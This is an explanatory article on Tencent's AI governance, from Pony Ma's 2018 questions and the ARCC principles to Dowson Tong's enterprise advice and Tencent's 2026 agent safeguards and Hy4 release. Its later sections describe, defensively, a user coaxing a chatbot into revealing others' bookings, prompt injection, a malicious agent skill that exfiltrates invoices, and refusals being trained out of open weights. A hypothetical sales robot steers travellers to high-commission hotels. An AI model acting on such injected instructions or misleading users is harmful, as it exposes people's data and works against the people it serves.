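# Dowson Tong on trustworthy AI and Tencent's governance principles

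## Pony Ma's four questions of 2018 and the principles made from them

Tencent is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. Its messaging and social services connect more than a billion people, and it also publishes video games and sells advertising, cloud computing and financial technology, as Dowson Tong said in TechRound's *A Chat with Dowson Tong*. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng, 马化腾) co-founded the company in 1998 and is its chairman and chief executive, according to Tencent's *MA Huateng (Pony Ma)*. In September 2018, Ma publicly asked four questions about where AI was heading. Colleagues at Tencent then turned them into the principles that AI should be available (可用), reliable (可靠), comprehensible (可知) and controllable (可控). The principles are usually called ARCC, after their English initials.

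Tong (Tang Daosheng, 汤道生) is a senior executive vice president of Tencent and chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which sells cloud, AI and database technology to businesses. According to Tencent's *TONG Taosang (Dowson Tong)*, the group's customers are in finance, the car industry, healthcare, education and retail. Since 2025 Tong has also run products for the wider public, including the Yuanbao assistant and WorkBuddy, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions). Tencent set up the group in 2018, Tong wrote in *Tencent Cloud and Smart Industries Group CEO on the Business Growth* (2022). Tong, an engineer who had worked at Oracle and then run Tencent's social networks, has led the company's work for industry since October 2018, according to One Giant Leap's *Dowson Tong*. Ma had asked the four questions a few weeks earlier.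 The principles came from Tencent's research institute, and Tong came to them and to Ma's questions as the executive responsible for selling AI to banks and hospitals.

### The speech in Shanghai

Ma spoke on 17 September 2018, the opening day of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The next day, CDA, a data analysts' group, put together a Chinese transcript, which is available as Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*.

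Most of the speech was a tour of Tencent's business. Ma pointed to a screen beside the stage, where Tencent software was captioning and translating the speech with no human interpreter to help it, and talked about Miying, a system that helps doctors to read medical images. Social consequences came last. AI, Ma said, might become a master key that releases the potential of every earlier tool, and criminals in China had already picked it up: they were using it to hide the spread of viruses and to aim online fraud more precisely. Ma then put four questions to AI practitioners around the world, in this order:

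1. Comprehensible: can AI's algorithms become clear and transparent, and can people explain them?
2. Controllable: how can people keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole? Must a specific person still, in the end, answer for a decision that an AI has made?
3. Available: can as many people as possible use AI and share in its gains, so that no technological gap opens up?
4. Reliable: can AI repair its own flaws fast enough to be truly safe, stable and dependable?

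Ma left all four questions open. In the most exact one, he asked whether a specific person (具体的人), such as an identifiable engineer, doctor or manager, needed to answer for each automated decision. Such a rule would go further than the principle that "humans" should be responsible for AI, which almost anyone will accept, because it would change how a company organises its work.

The press gave the questions less attention than Tencent later did. Zhang (2018), in *Business leaders have their say on AI*, gave them one sentence. Xu (2018), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*, reported the viruses and the fraud but not the questions.

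Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, spoke after Ma and presented four principles. Li said the highest principle is that AI must be safe and controllable. He also said that innovation in AI should give people more equal access to technical abilities, that AI's value is in teaching people and helping them grow without replacing or surpassing them, and that its final ideal is to bring people more freedom and possibility. Both lists include control and wide access. Ma's also includes explanation, which Li's does not, and it ranks no item above the others.

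### Jason Si's elaboration

Jason Si (司晓) turned the questions into principles. Si has a doctorate in law and is a Tencent vice president and dean of the Tencent Research Institute, where the work is industry analysis and policy research, according to Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Tencent Research Institute credits Si with the English name, which sounds like "ark": Noah's Ark preserved human civilisation, and an "ethical ark" should do something similar for the healthy development of AI. The acronym needed a new order, so availability moved to the front and comprehensibility, with which Ma had begun, fell to third place. (Seng Yee Lau, another senior executive vice president, kept Ma's order in an article for 环球网 (2019) and still told readers that the initials spell ARCC. In that order they spell CCAR.)

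Versions of ARCC appear on the institute's web page, in a longer article with examples, and in a set of slides. The article is the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, which TechNode (2019) also ran in May 2019. The slides are Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020).

Under "available", Si kept Ma's hope that as many people as possible should be able to use AI. Si added that developers should respect human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and that AI should enhance human wisdom and creativity. Si also added fairness, which Ma had raised only as a matter of access. Data should be accurate, up to date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative, and developers should look for bias and remove it while they build a system, an approach Si calls ethics by design. The May 2019 article has little more on the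 link between fairness and access than an assertion that an available AI is a fair one, but a lending model that wrongly turns down the members of some group is not available to them in any useful sense.

Reliability covers testing, defence against cyberattacks and unintended consequences, and privacy, which developers should build in from the start. The example in the May 2019 article is Tencent's self-driving cars, which drove more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company got its licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. That was a real test, but a thousand kilometres is a short distance for finding rare failures. The institute also lists digital, physical and political security. The 2020 slides replace "political" with "social", and the institute explains neither word.

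On comprehensibility, Ma had asked whether algorithms could become clear and transparent. Si narrowed the question, replying in effect that different people need different amounts of transparency. A regulator needs deep technical detail, a user needs a decision explained in simple words, and a company may weigh its intellectual property before disclosing anything. By 2020 the institute had added data privacy and the safety of the application to what a company may weigh, and had made clear that an explanation need not include the complete algorithm. In exchange, people should have the right to know a system's purpose, function, limits and effects, to challenge a decision that AI made or helped to make, and to get relief if they are harmed.

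The last principle, control, begins with effective control by humans. Si then asks developers to weigh benefits against risks and to set a boundary for the uses of AI. Another clause says that artificial general intelligence, which would equal people across the whole range of mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them, should serve the interests of humanity if they appear. Ma had mentioned neither in Shanghai, so the clause is a real addition, but it has little substance. The institute's page puts it under the heading "precautionary principle", a term that normally means that whoever wants to go ahead must first show that it is safe. Si's clause states a goal but doesn't require anyone to show safety. The 2020 slides use the heading "precautionary measures", and according to the May 2019 article, worries about extinction should not hold back new technology.

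Two points in Ma's speech are missing from the principles. He had asked whether AI could repair its flaws fast enough, but ARCC does not mention the speed of repair, and reliability there is mostly a matter of testing and safeguards. He had also asked about an identifiable person who would be responsible for AI. The institute's web page mentions no such person, and the 2020 slides have only a line to the effect that humans take responsibility for AI. In the 2019 article, Lau wrote only about further settling who bears responsibility for what an AI decides.

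### The official vocabulary

Two of Ma's four words, "reliable" and "controllable", were already state policy. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council pledged to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" while making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ma spoke in front of Li Qiang, Shanghai's party secretary, who had just read out a letter of congratulation from Xi Jinping. Ma probably chose the two words with the official phrase in mind, though he did not cite the plan. Comprehensibility and wide access are not part of that phrase and are more distinctive to Ma's list.

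Similar wording appeared in later official statements. A month after the conference, Xi told the Politburo that China must ensure the security, reliability and controllability of AI. China's national AI governance principles of June 2019 open with much the same words, in the English text from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). In September 2021 the national committee on AI governance (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) issued ethics norms with six basic requirements, including that AI be "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信).

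"Trustworthy AI" (可信AI) is now the common Chinese term for AI that is dependable, explainable and fair, protects data and is subject to clear responsibility. Much of this definition appears in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by CAICT and JD Explore Academy. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and JD Explore Academy is a research laboratory of the online retailer JD. In MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), Matt Sheehan called the paper China's first high-profile white paper on the subject and translated its five features of a trustworthy system: people can rely on it and control it, its workings are open and explainable, it protects data, it is clear who is responsible for what, and it is inclusive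 and allows for diversity.

All five have some counterpart in ARCC as it stood in 2020, but this does not show that CAICT borrowed from Tencent. Sheehan found that the list matches one from the consultancy Deloitte almost exactly and is close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the white paper includes a long review of foreign initiatives. Tencent was also looking at work from abroad. Lau told WARC that the European Union's data protection law had been "a huge inspiration", and the May 2019 article includes praise for the Asilomar AI Principles and for the ethics programme of the engineers' association IEEE. ARCC looks like one company's attempt to state its principles in terms that officials, firms and international bodies were all settling on in the same few years. CAICT and JD went further on how to put principles into practice, recommending more legislation,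 commercial insurance for AI, caution in research on artificial general intelligence, and techniques such as federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their raw data.

### Tech for Good

Tencent developed ARCC alongside an older slogan, Tech for Good (科技向善). The slogan started as a project that Si launched at the research institute, and Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* dates it from 2017. It calls for letting new technology benefit most people, and for taking responsibility in products and services so that people use technology well and do not misuse it. The project was modest, with talks, surveys, case studies, an award and a yearly forum. Chen Yidan, another of Tencent's founders, soon used the phrase in the title of a message in Tencent's corporate social responsibility report for 2017.

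Ma took up the slogan "Tech for Good" in earnest in 2019. In March, as a deputy to the National People's Congress, he submitted a proposal on technology ethics under that slogan. Chen Chao (陈超, 2019) reported in *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* that on 6 May, at a summit on digital China, Ma said he hoped Tech for Good would become Tencent's vision and mission. Lau had just taken a version for AI, "AI for Good", to Dubai, and Lau (2019) tied it to the company's slogan in *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*.

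Tencent formally changed its mission on 11 November 2019, by which time the wording had grown longer. The new mission, set out in Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019), puts the customer first. It replaced a promise to improve the quality of life through "internet value-added services", which Tencent had used for 14 years according to KrASIA's *Tencent celebrates 21st anniversary with new corporate philosophy*. Tencent still calls Tech for Good the foundation of its AI principles.

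### The principles as rules

An outsider could check some of ARCC, such as whether a product tells its users what it is for and where it fails, whether there is a way to challenge an automated decision, and whether a company has records of testing a system. But the outsider could check only that these things exist, because the institute asks for "vigorous" testing, "reasonable" expectations of performance and explanation "where appropriate" without setting any figure or standard by which to judge them. There may have been good reason for this at the time. A survey of Chinese AI ethics, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, found explainable AI, strict safety testing and ethical evaluation still too immature for wide commercial use, so perhaps nobody could have met a more precise rule.

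The clause on risk has a different fault. Si wrote that benefits must substantially outweigh the *controllable* risks. Read literally, this leaves out uncontrollable risks, which a principle of control ought to address first. Perhaps Si meant the boundary on applications to cover them, but the institute names no use outside that boundary.

The principles can also conflict, most plainly over access and control. The more people can use an AI system, the more of them will be criminals of the sort Ma described just before asking the four questions. A developer that publishes open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, gives very wide access and cannot take it back, while one that vets every customer keeps more control but shuts people out. Either could cite ARCC in its defence, because Si gave no order of priority. Li's principles settle the conflict, at least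 on paper, by putting safety and control first.

Complete and representative data help reduce bias, but a company that gathers such data holds more personal information, which conflicts with privacy. The institute also lists political security under reliability and freedom of expression and information under comprehensibility. When someone asks a Chinese chatbot about a subject the authorities restrict, its developer has to favour one over the other, and ARCC does not help it choose. Si directly addressed only one conflict, the one between transparency and trade secrets, by letting the amount of disclosure vary with the audience.

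Si acknowledged that ethics is "just the beginning" of a spectrum of rules that runs from social conventions and self-regulation through binding standards and regulations to criminal law and international law. ARCC is at the light end of this spectrum, according to the May 2019 article. A team that ignores it faces no penalty. ARCC includes impact assessments and ethics boards only as "potential mechanisms" against bias. Si also recommends audits as a way to make algorithms understandable, but the institute's page doesn't name anyone to carry them out.

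In the March 2019 proposal, Ma asked the state for national ethics codes for new technologies and for support of ethics reviews, self-regulatory bodies and industry standards. He also wanted safety standards for AI applications, action against new crimes involving data and AI, and a common ethical framework for the whole world. CAICT offered a form of outside check in April 2021, when it invited Chinese companies to submit their products to its first official evaluation of trustworthy AI. Sheehan expected the tests to be crude at first and to become stronger over time.

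## What Dowson Tong tells businesses about AI they can trust

In July 2023, Dowson Tong gave a keynote on how companies should use large AI models. He spoke at the annual conference where Pony Ma had asked his four questions in Shanghai almost five years earlier. Tencent published an edited English version, with some of Tong's earlier comments added, as *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (2023). It is a sales speech that leads up to a product, but Tong also gives a fairly clear account of what he thought a business needs before it can rely on AI. His later remarks partly build on this account and partly depart from it.

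### Industry models

Tong began with a weakness of general models, which learn from public literature and the web, where there are errors and biases. Tong said they can solve "up to 80 percent of problems across various scenarios" but often fall short of what a particular company needs. 文汇报 (2023), a Shanghai newspaper, gave a looser figure in Chinese, quoting Tong as saying that a general model could solve 70 to 80 percent of problems in 100 scenarios but might not fully meet a company's needs in a given one. Tong cited no test for either version, so the number is best read as a rule of thumb, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A general model can describe the beaches of Hainan, but on its own it has no access to a travel company's refund terms or the number of rooms free tonight, and a customer-service system that answers without this information may be worse than none.

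Tong's solution was to specialise models in stages. A developer trains a general model further on material from one sector, such as finance or tourism, to produce an industry model. A company then trains the industry model on its own data. This last step, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like those in the company's examples more likely. Tong said the resulting model would be more precise, need fewer resources and be cheaper and easier to improve. That is plausible for narrow jobs, since a small model costs less per answer than a large one and a hotel desk doesn't need most of a large model's abilities. But Tong gave no measurements of accuracy or cost.

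Other Chinese suppliers were making the same case. Hu Houkun, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said on the first day of the conference that large models should go deep into practical uses. The newspaper 文汇报 described a broad move from general models to industry ones. The software company Transwarp (星环科技) launched a model for investment research there, after collecting specialist text for three years. All these companies had an interest in persuading businesses that a general chatbot was not enough.

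Tong advised companies to start from a specific business need, comply with regulations, protect data, obtain good training data and use a cloud vendor's tools. Tencent had just launched a service of this kind, with models for finance, healthcare, media and education that customers could adapt with their own data.

Tong's main example was a customer-service robot that Tencent had created with a leading online travel company he did not name. They started from a tourism model and refined it with the company's data. Tong said the robot gives accurate and detailed answers, but he did not say how often it was wrong. He said it also plans whole holidays, including transport and hotels, with direct booking links, and helps turn enquiries into sales.

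### How the safeguards work

Tong named three data protections (private deployment, access control and encryption) and said that companies should keep testing and improving a model after they deploy it. He did not explain how these work or say which the travel company used. Still, a robot that handles names, travel dates and bookings is a useful example for showing what each could do.

Private deployment means running the model in an environment reserved for one customer, either in the customer's own data centre or in a closed-off part of the vendor's cloud. When a traveller asks to move a hotel booking to Friday, the software has to send the model both the question and the booking. On a shared service, that text goes to computers the vendor runs for many customers, and the travel company relies on the vendor's promises about who can read it and how long it is kept. Under private deployment,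 the text and the fine-tuned model both stay in the environment reserved for the company. Keeping the model there matters because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them later. Private deployment does not improve the answers, though, or stop a traveller from persuading the robot to show another person's itinerary.

Access control is meant to prevent that. It sets which people and programs may read which records and take which actions. These rules have to apply before any data reach the model, so that the software looks up only the bookings of the traveller who has logged in and the robot has no others to reveal. If the robot instead receives everybody's bookings with an instruction to reveal only the right one, a user could get round the instruction with a cleverly worded question.

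Fine-tuning complicates this because once a company has trained a model on customer records, traces of them may be spread through its parameters, and nobody can block a particular user from only some of those traces. A travel company would do better to fine-tune on destination guides and refund rules and keep personal bookings in a database. In 2023 Tong spoke only of "enterprise data", without making this distinction. He came closer to it in an October 2026 interview with several news outlets, which the business news site Jiemian (界面新闻) published as *对话腾讯汤道生* (2026). He pointed out that a database alone carries little business logic and few access permissions, which is a problem when an assistant draws on sensitive data for different employees.

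Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the travel company if a thief copies a disk or intercepts traffic. But an ordinary system has to decrypt a booking before the model can work on it, so encryption gives little protection against anyone who controls the machine at that moment. And if the cloud vendor holds the keys, the travel company still has to trust the vendor.

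Continued testing is the only one of the four that deals with wrong answers. The travel company would keep a set of real questions with staff-checked answers, run each new version of the robot on them, and hold back any version that did worse. It would also have to update the set as fares and visa rules change.

Tong explained further why this is difficult in a public conversation with Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), Tencent's chief AI scientist, in June 2026. In the transcript, 界面新闻's *汤道生对话姚顺雨* (2026), Tong compares older software to pre-made dishes that customers pick from a menu. A company can test everything on a menu, but it cannot predict what users will ask of an AI product, because they can ask for whatever they like in their own words. Tong concluded that testing has to start earlier in development and that teams need to think ahead about how to judge open-ended answers. He recalled that the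 Yuanbao assistant had early trouble following instructions over several turns of a conversation, and that real users revised their requests in ways quite unlike those in public benchmarks.

Tong also said that "alignment" (对齐) is hard. AI safety researchers usually use the word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Tong mostly meant that the people in a company who design a product and those who train its model need to agree on what a good answer is. If they don't, he said, the product becomes unpredictable, and confused training may even make it behave randomly. He told reporters the same day that product, model, evaluation and data all have to line up, according to 钛媒体's *汤道生明确了一件事* (2026). The two meanings overlap, since a badly chosen reward in training can cause problems in either sense, but Tong was concerned with products that disappoint their users.

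### From company models to a choice of models

In September 2024 Tong was talking less about what models could do than about whether spending on them made sense. Zhitong's *Tencent's Tang Daosheng* (2024) quotes him as saying that the field suffered from "internal competition", probably a translation of 内卷, the Chinese word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. Tong said many people had first believed that large models would quickly change the world, and some had since decided that the models looked good but were not practical. He thought both views were mistaken and wanted a return to normal business logic. This bears on trust indirectly, because a bank that builds its customer service on a model needs the supplier to stay in business for the next five years, and a supplier that spends without regard to returns may not.

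At a Tencent summit in May 2025, Tong presented a strategy with four parts: large models, agents, knowledge bases and infrastructure. *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Tong wanted companies to be able to build agents that "understand the business, can execute tasks, deliver results, and ensure strong security".

Knowledge bases are the biggest change from the 2023 advice. A fine-tuned model stores what it has learned about a company in its parameters, so changing that information requires more training. With a knowledge base, software can search the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and give the model both the passages and the question. The travel company could then correct a refund rule by editing one page, its staff could see which page an answer came from, and access rules could apply to each document.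 Tong did not present this as a correction of his earlier advice, but a knowledge base can do much of what he had recommended a company model for, and it fits his concern for data better.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Tong's main theme was choice. He said in a Tencent Cloud press release (2026) that customers want to choose among models, so Tencent's tools should be "model agnostic", meaning they work with models from different developers. He also warned that AI "simply won't scale" if it costs too much to use, according to Tencent's own account, *Unlocking AI for All and Bringing Value Within Reach* (2026). The same account credits open-source communities with helping to bring down the cost of running models over the previous 18 months.

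Tong gave more practical reasons in the October interview, telling 界面新闻 and the other outlets that many customers do not want to tie their agents to one model because the rankings may change every two weeks and prices differ from task to task. In his keynote at Tencent's conference that week, he said the biggest problem for companies adopting agents was too many broken connections, not weak models. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯的Agent生态，在造一种“看得见全局”的AI* (2026) reported that the remedy was to link people, tools, systems and data so that a model could understand the business. In this approach, a company's own data still matter, but mainly as reference material for the model while it works.

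A business has a real choice only if it is free to leave a supplier. A reporter asked Tong whether a company that stopped using WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, could take its accumulated agents and "skills" with it. Tong answered that the skills are portable because they are only text descriptions, and added that as a supplier he naturally hopes customers will stay. He did not say whether the agents are portable too.

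In August 2026 Tong wrote an essay for Tencent's internal magazine about the company's AI strategy and main products. In it he divided agents into personal agents, which follow the user's wishes, and service agents, which follow those of the organisation that provides a service. An employee might ask a personal agent for a report on a client. If the report needs customer data or price rules, a service agent checks the employee's identity and permissions and returns only what the employee may see. According to 紫牛新闻's *腾讯汤道生谈AI长跑* (2026), Tong wrote that service agents must take responsibility for all the data they put out and must prevent misuse by users. This is a sensible design requirement but an incomplete account of responsibility, because a program cannot compensate a client or lose its job. It leaves open Ma's 2018 question of whether a specific person must answer for an AI's decision.

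### Tong on artificial general intelligence

Tong's best-known remark on artificial general intelligence (AGI) also comes from Davos. He said people tend to think of AI as "one big super system" and call it AGI, when in fact many types of model serve different purposes. (Tencent's two versions of the quotation differ slightly in wording.) He was describing how companies use AI now. He did not say that AGI was impossible, or discuss when it might arrive or whether it would be dangerous.

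In the August essay, Tong also wrote that a company like Tencent must keep investing in large models and stay close to the most advanced basic research. Yao was more explicit about the aim. In the fuller transcript of their June conversation, 半月谈's *万字长文讲清AI最新趋势及如何真正落地* (2026), Yao says that China should have a long-term organisation built around AGI. Tong replied that AI is a long race in which a company has to be realistic about its strengths and weaknesses, but he did not discuss AGI.

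财经网's *腾讯汤道生：WorkBuddy 将开放架构，支持企业自建 Agent 网络* (2026) lists the models that Tong offered customers in October 2026 as Tencent's own Hunyuan, along with DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi. These are all general-purpose models, so a customer who picks one for a particular job chooses a supplier and a price but does not make the system any narrower. The argument that narrow systems are safer, because they are easier to test and do less damage when they fail, therefore fits Tencent's products badly, and Tong did not use it to support the preference for many models.

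### The 2023 speech and the four principles

The edited text of the 2023 speech contains neither the four principles nor the phrase "trustworthy AI". Any comparison with ARCC is therefore an interpretation, and Tong may not have had the principles in mind.

Three of Ma's principles have a recognisable commercial counterpart in what Tong said. By "available", Ma meant that as many people as possible should share in the gains from AI. The nearest equivalent in Tong's speech is a range of industry models that companies can afford to adapt, and later, at Davos, he spoke of choice and low cost. He also encouraged young people there to learn with freely accessible AI tools, which is closer to what Ma had asked for. The counterpart of "reliable" is accuracy on a company's own questions and data, maintained by testing. The counterpart of "controllable" is the customer's control over its data and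 who may use it, a much smaller matter than Ma's question about keeping AI from harming humanity.

Nothing in Tong's text corresponds to "comprehensible." He did not explain how a company, or a person affected by an automated decision, might find out why a model gave a particular answer. He said that sales staff could question their business data in ordinary language, but that helps them understand the business, not the model. He mentioned ethics only once, near the end, when he acknowledged that AI raises challenges "around human development, ethics and education" before saying that its ultimate goal is to serve industries, people and society.

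财经网's report of Tong's keynote on 29 October 2026 uses the term 可信AI (trustworthy AI) as the name of a Tencent governance system meant to keep agents' behaviour controllable (可控), their work traceable (可溯) and their data manageable (可管). The term appears in the reporter's summary, not in a sentence attributed to Tong, though he very likely said it or had it on a slide. "Controllable" is also one of Ma's four words, and traceability helps a little with comprehensibility, since a log shows what an agent did, though not necessarily why. The report does not mention ARCC. There is no known speech from 2018 onwards in which Tong names the four principles or uses the slogan Tech for Good, so the principles should not be attributed to him.

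### Tong as a seller

An obvious objection is that this is product marketing, since Tong runs the cloud business that sells the safeguards he recommends. The travel company is unnamed, and the 80 percent figure has no source. His argument also changed with Tencent's products, from industry models in 2023 to agents and open platforms in 2026.

In June 2026 Tong said that the teams behind WorkBuddy and the coding assistant CodeBuddy had no commercial targets yet. In October he said that WorkBuddy's small revenue from companies came mainly from meeting their needs for security, monitoring and management. Tencent therefore profits from customers' worries about trust, but the fact that companies pay for this and little else suggests that the worries are real. Tong also said that he now heard less from companies about whether to use AI than about how to build a safe environment for it.

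The best reply to the objection is that leaked data and wrong answers are the harms a business customer is likely to meet first. China Resources Trust (华润信托), a financial company, uses an agent built on Tencent's platform to read bond orders in chat groups, break them down and enter them into the trading system. 江 (2026) reports in *员工用AI都变快了，企业增收为何没跟上？* that, by Tencent Cloud's figures, the agent's accuracy at breaking down orders rose from a little over 80 percent to 98 percent. If that means 98 orders in 100, the agent still gets 2 in every 100 wrong, and the company still has people confirm the key steps. 江 also points out that an agent allowed to look up one client's holdings should not be able to see every client's. Tong's safeguards address these problems, which a bond trader has more immediate reason to worry about than superintelligence.

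Wang Huixing (王慧星), Tencent Cloud's chief technology officer, spoke after Tong at the October conference. IT168's account of his talk, *腾讯王慧星：不绑定模型与工具，打造一个更开放的WorkBuddy生态* (2026), makes a similar point, that if permissions fail or nobody checks an agent's results, the damage can spread from one person's work to a whole business process.

This reply establishes that the harms are real, but not that Tencent's safeguards reduce them. Judging that would require error and leak rates from someone other than Tencent. There is also some reason for caution about the benefits. Tong said in October that AI had proved itself in office work, and his first test was whether people would be willing to give it up. In an August 2026 McKinsey survey that 江 cites, 80 percent of respondents said that AI had made them more efficient, but only 37 percent thought it had added to their company's profits. Tong acknowledged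 that a company that pays for AI without reorganising its work may see no return.

The reply also covers only harms to the buyer. The travel company's robot answers travellers' questions, but it is also meant to sell them holidays. If it recommends the hotel that pays the highest commission, it leaks no data and its answer may be completely accurate. The travel company has no complaint, and none of the safeguards in the 2023 speech would help the traveller.

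## Tencent's AI governance in 2026

Tencent's current statement on AI is a list of five Responsible AI Principles, which the company issued in its environmental, social and governance report for 2025. They also appear in Chinese in Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, a report on its social projects, and Tencent has an English version on its website. In shortened form:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good.
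2. Tencent keeps improving its framework for managing AI risk, which covers privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and the prevention of misuse.
3. Tencent has a mechanism for finding and responding to risks in research and development, deployment and operation. It sets "safety red lines" and keeps improving its safeguards.
4. Tencent tells users what its AI can and cannot do, with clear explanations or labels.
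5. Tencent works with others on technical standards and in technical communities so that AI develops responsibly.

### What remains of ARCC

The new principles keep privacy, security and fairness from ARCC and group them together as risks to manage. Comprehensibility now covers less, because the new list leaves out the rights Jason Si set out to challenge an AI's decision and to get relief. If a bank's model turned down a loan, the new principles would entitle the applicant to know that such models have limits, but not to contest the refusal.

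The five also omit human control and wide access. Access still matters to Pony Ma, who wrote in a letter at the front of the social report that a society in which only 1,000 people can use AI will hardly innovate, while 100 million or a billion users would keep improving it. He also called AI safety an invisible infrastructure and compared it to a road, which needs guardrails and signs as well as a sound surface.

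The main addition is the promise to handle risks at every stage, including after release, when some faults first appear. It partly restores Ma's 2018 question about how fast AI could repair its flaws, which ARCC had left out. In both the Chinese and English versions, Tencent promises to respond quickly to hazards it has found, but only in the English does it also claim it can identify them quickly, which is harder. Neither version sets a time limit.

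A red line usually means a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Tencent's principles do not show where its red lines are, who drew them, who could stop a product for crossing one, or whether the public would be told. Ma used the phrase in his letter without giving an example. A usable red line might be that Tencent will not release a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, with a named test for that ability and a named person to make the decision. The company may have such rules internally, and it could publish a list of forbidden outcomes without revealing much that would help attackers.

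Tencent can set rules precise enough for anyone to check whether they are in force. For example, the social report describes a service that lets families follow a relative's location. To prevent misuse, Tencent restricts the service to people under 22 or over 55 and requires both an identity card and a face scan.

In the report, Tencent acknowledges that AI is not good by nature and assigns developers the "first responsibility" (第一责任) for it, with regulators, the public and users sharing in its governance. This places responsibility on companies rather than on a specific person. In his own letter, Tencent's president, Martin Lau (刘炽平), warned that once a company deploys an AI system at scale, a mistaken idea of what people need spreads just as fast. He wanted the people affected to help define the problem, because AI can calculate a match but cannot decide what matters more. Tencent does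 not credit the five principles to any individual, so there are no grounds for attributing them to Dowson Tong.

### Zhu Dianjun on protecting models and agents

Zhu Dianjun (朱殿君), a Tencent vice president and its editor-in-chief, gave a more concrete account on 15 September 2026, at a forum on AI safety governance in Jinan during China's national cybersecurity week. According to 赵广立 (2026), in *腾讯朱殿君*, Zhu said that the more capable a model is, the greater the responsibility for safety, and described protection in training, operation and applications.

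Tencent uses separate computing resources to clean data, train models and run them, so that data from one process do not reach another. This is meant to prevent leaks of training data and model files. If Tencent later publishes a model's weights, the model file needs to stay secret only until the release, but the training data may still contain information that should stay private.

Tencent runs its deployed models inside a trusted execution environment, an area that special hardware seals off from other software on the same machine. This narrows the gap that ordinary encryption leaves. For example, the travel company in Tong's 2023 speech could send a booking that becomes readable only inside the sealed area. The travel company would still have to trust the hardware maker and would need proof that the sealed area was genuine.

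In applications, a firewall inspects a model's inputs and outputs. It looks for unauthorised access, theft of computing power, floods of traffic and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Separate systems filter content.

AI agents need more than this because they take actions. Zhu described three layers of defence. For example, suppose an employee asks an agent to turn a folder of invoices into a list of payments, and the agent uses an outside supplier's "skill", a set of instructions for such jobs.

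- **A restricted environment.** The agent works in a sandbox with fixed boundaries. It can open the invoice folder, and if it tries to read the payroll files the system blocks it at once.
- **Tool permissions.** The company authorises each tool separately, so permission to read invoices does not include permission to pay them. The system keeps a record of what the agent does. Zhu said this layer also prevents the storage of secret keys as plain text.
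- **Checks on outside suppliers.** Tencent's security team examines the skill together with the supplier.

The last check matters because agents follow what is written in skills, even if skills are only text, as Tong said. A malicious skill could include an instruction to send every invoice to a stranger. If the check missed it, the sandbox might still block the message. The layers would do little to stop an agent with permission to make payments from paying an honest supplier ten times too much, though the record would show the mistake afterwards.

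Zhu summed up the aims for agents in four words, of which only one is also among Ma's.

| Zhu's aim | What it means for agents | Nearest point in Ma's four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible (可视) | Knowing which AI assets a company has | Comprehensible, though Ma wanted explanations of algorithms |
| Controllable (可控) | Limiting what agents are allowed to do | Controllable, though Ma asked about harm to individuals and humanity |
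| Trustworthy (可信) | Securing the supply chain | Part of reliable |
| Traceable (可溯) | Auditing everything agents do | Who must answer for an AI's decision |

A company could meet all four of Zhu's aims and still be unable to explain any of its model's answers. "Trustworthy" here means only that outside components are safe to install, a much narrower meaning than in Chinese policy. Traceability is the most useful of the four for Ma's question about a specific person, since a good record shows who gave an agent its permissions. However, the record does not establish whether that person, the agent's maker or the employer should pay for the damage.

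Zhu's list suits a security department, and Zhu tied it to five Tencent products, including the firewall, a gateway for agents and a system that checks every user and device. 赵广立's account contains no figures for attacks stopped or missed and no mention of Tong. Six weeks later, 财经网 used two of the same words, "controllable" and "traceable", in its summary of Tong's keynote. Both men were probably using the company's common vocabulary.

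### Hy4 and its safeguards

Zhu's measures mostly protect a model and its users from theft, intrusion and loose permissions. A model may also give dangerous help to an authorized user, a risk Tencent addressed more directly with Hy4, its latest Hunyuan model.

Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model in late August 2026 and the finished model on 4 November. On 20 November it published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a small piece of text). The previous generation's preview had 295 billion parameters, according to 爱范儿's *实测混元Hy4 Preview* (2026). Hy4 can operate a computer through its screen and command line.

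Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" material, filtering out content on developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* (2026). Reuters put the decision in the context of a series of AI-driven cyberattacks worldwide, and reported that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had limited its newest model's offensive abilities a month earlier.

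Filtering the training data suits an open model. A developer can put a firewall in front of a model it hosts, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the firewall and train away the model's refusals. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add, because somebody has to collect the missing material and pay for the training. Filtering matters even more here because Tencent also released the pre-trained base model, as 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reported, and a base model has not yet had the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse.

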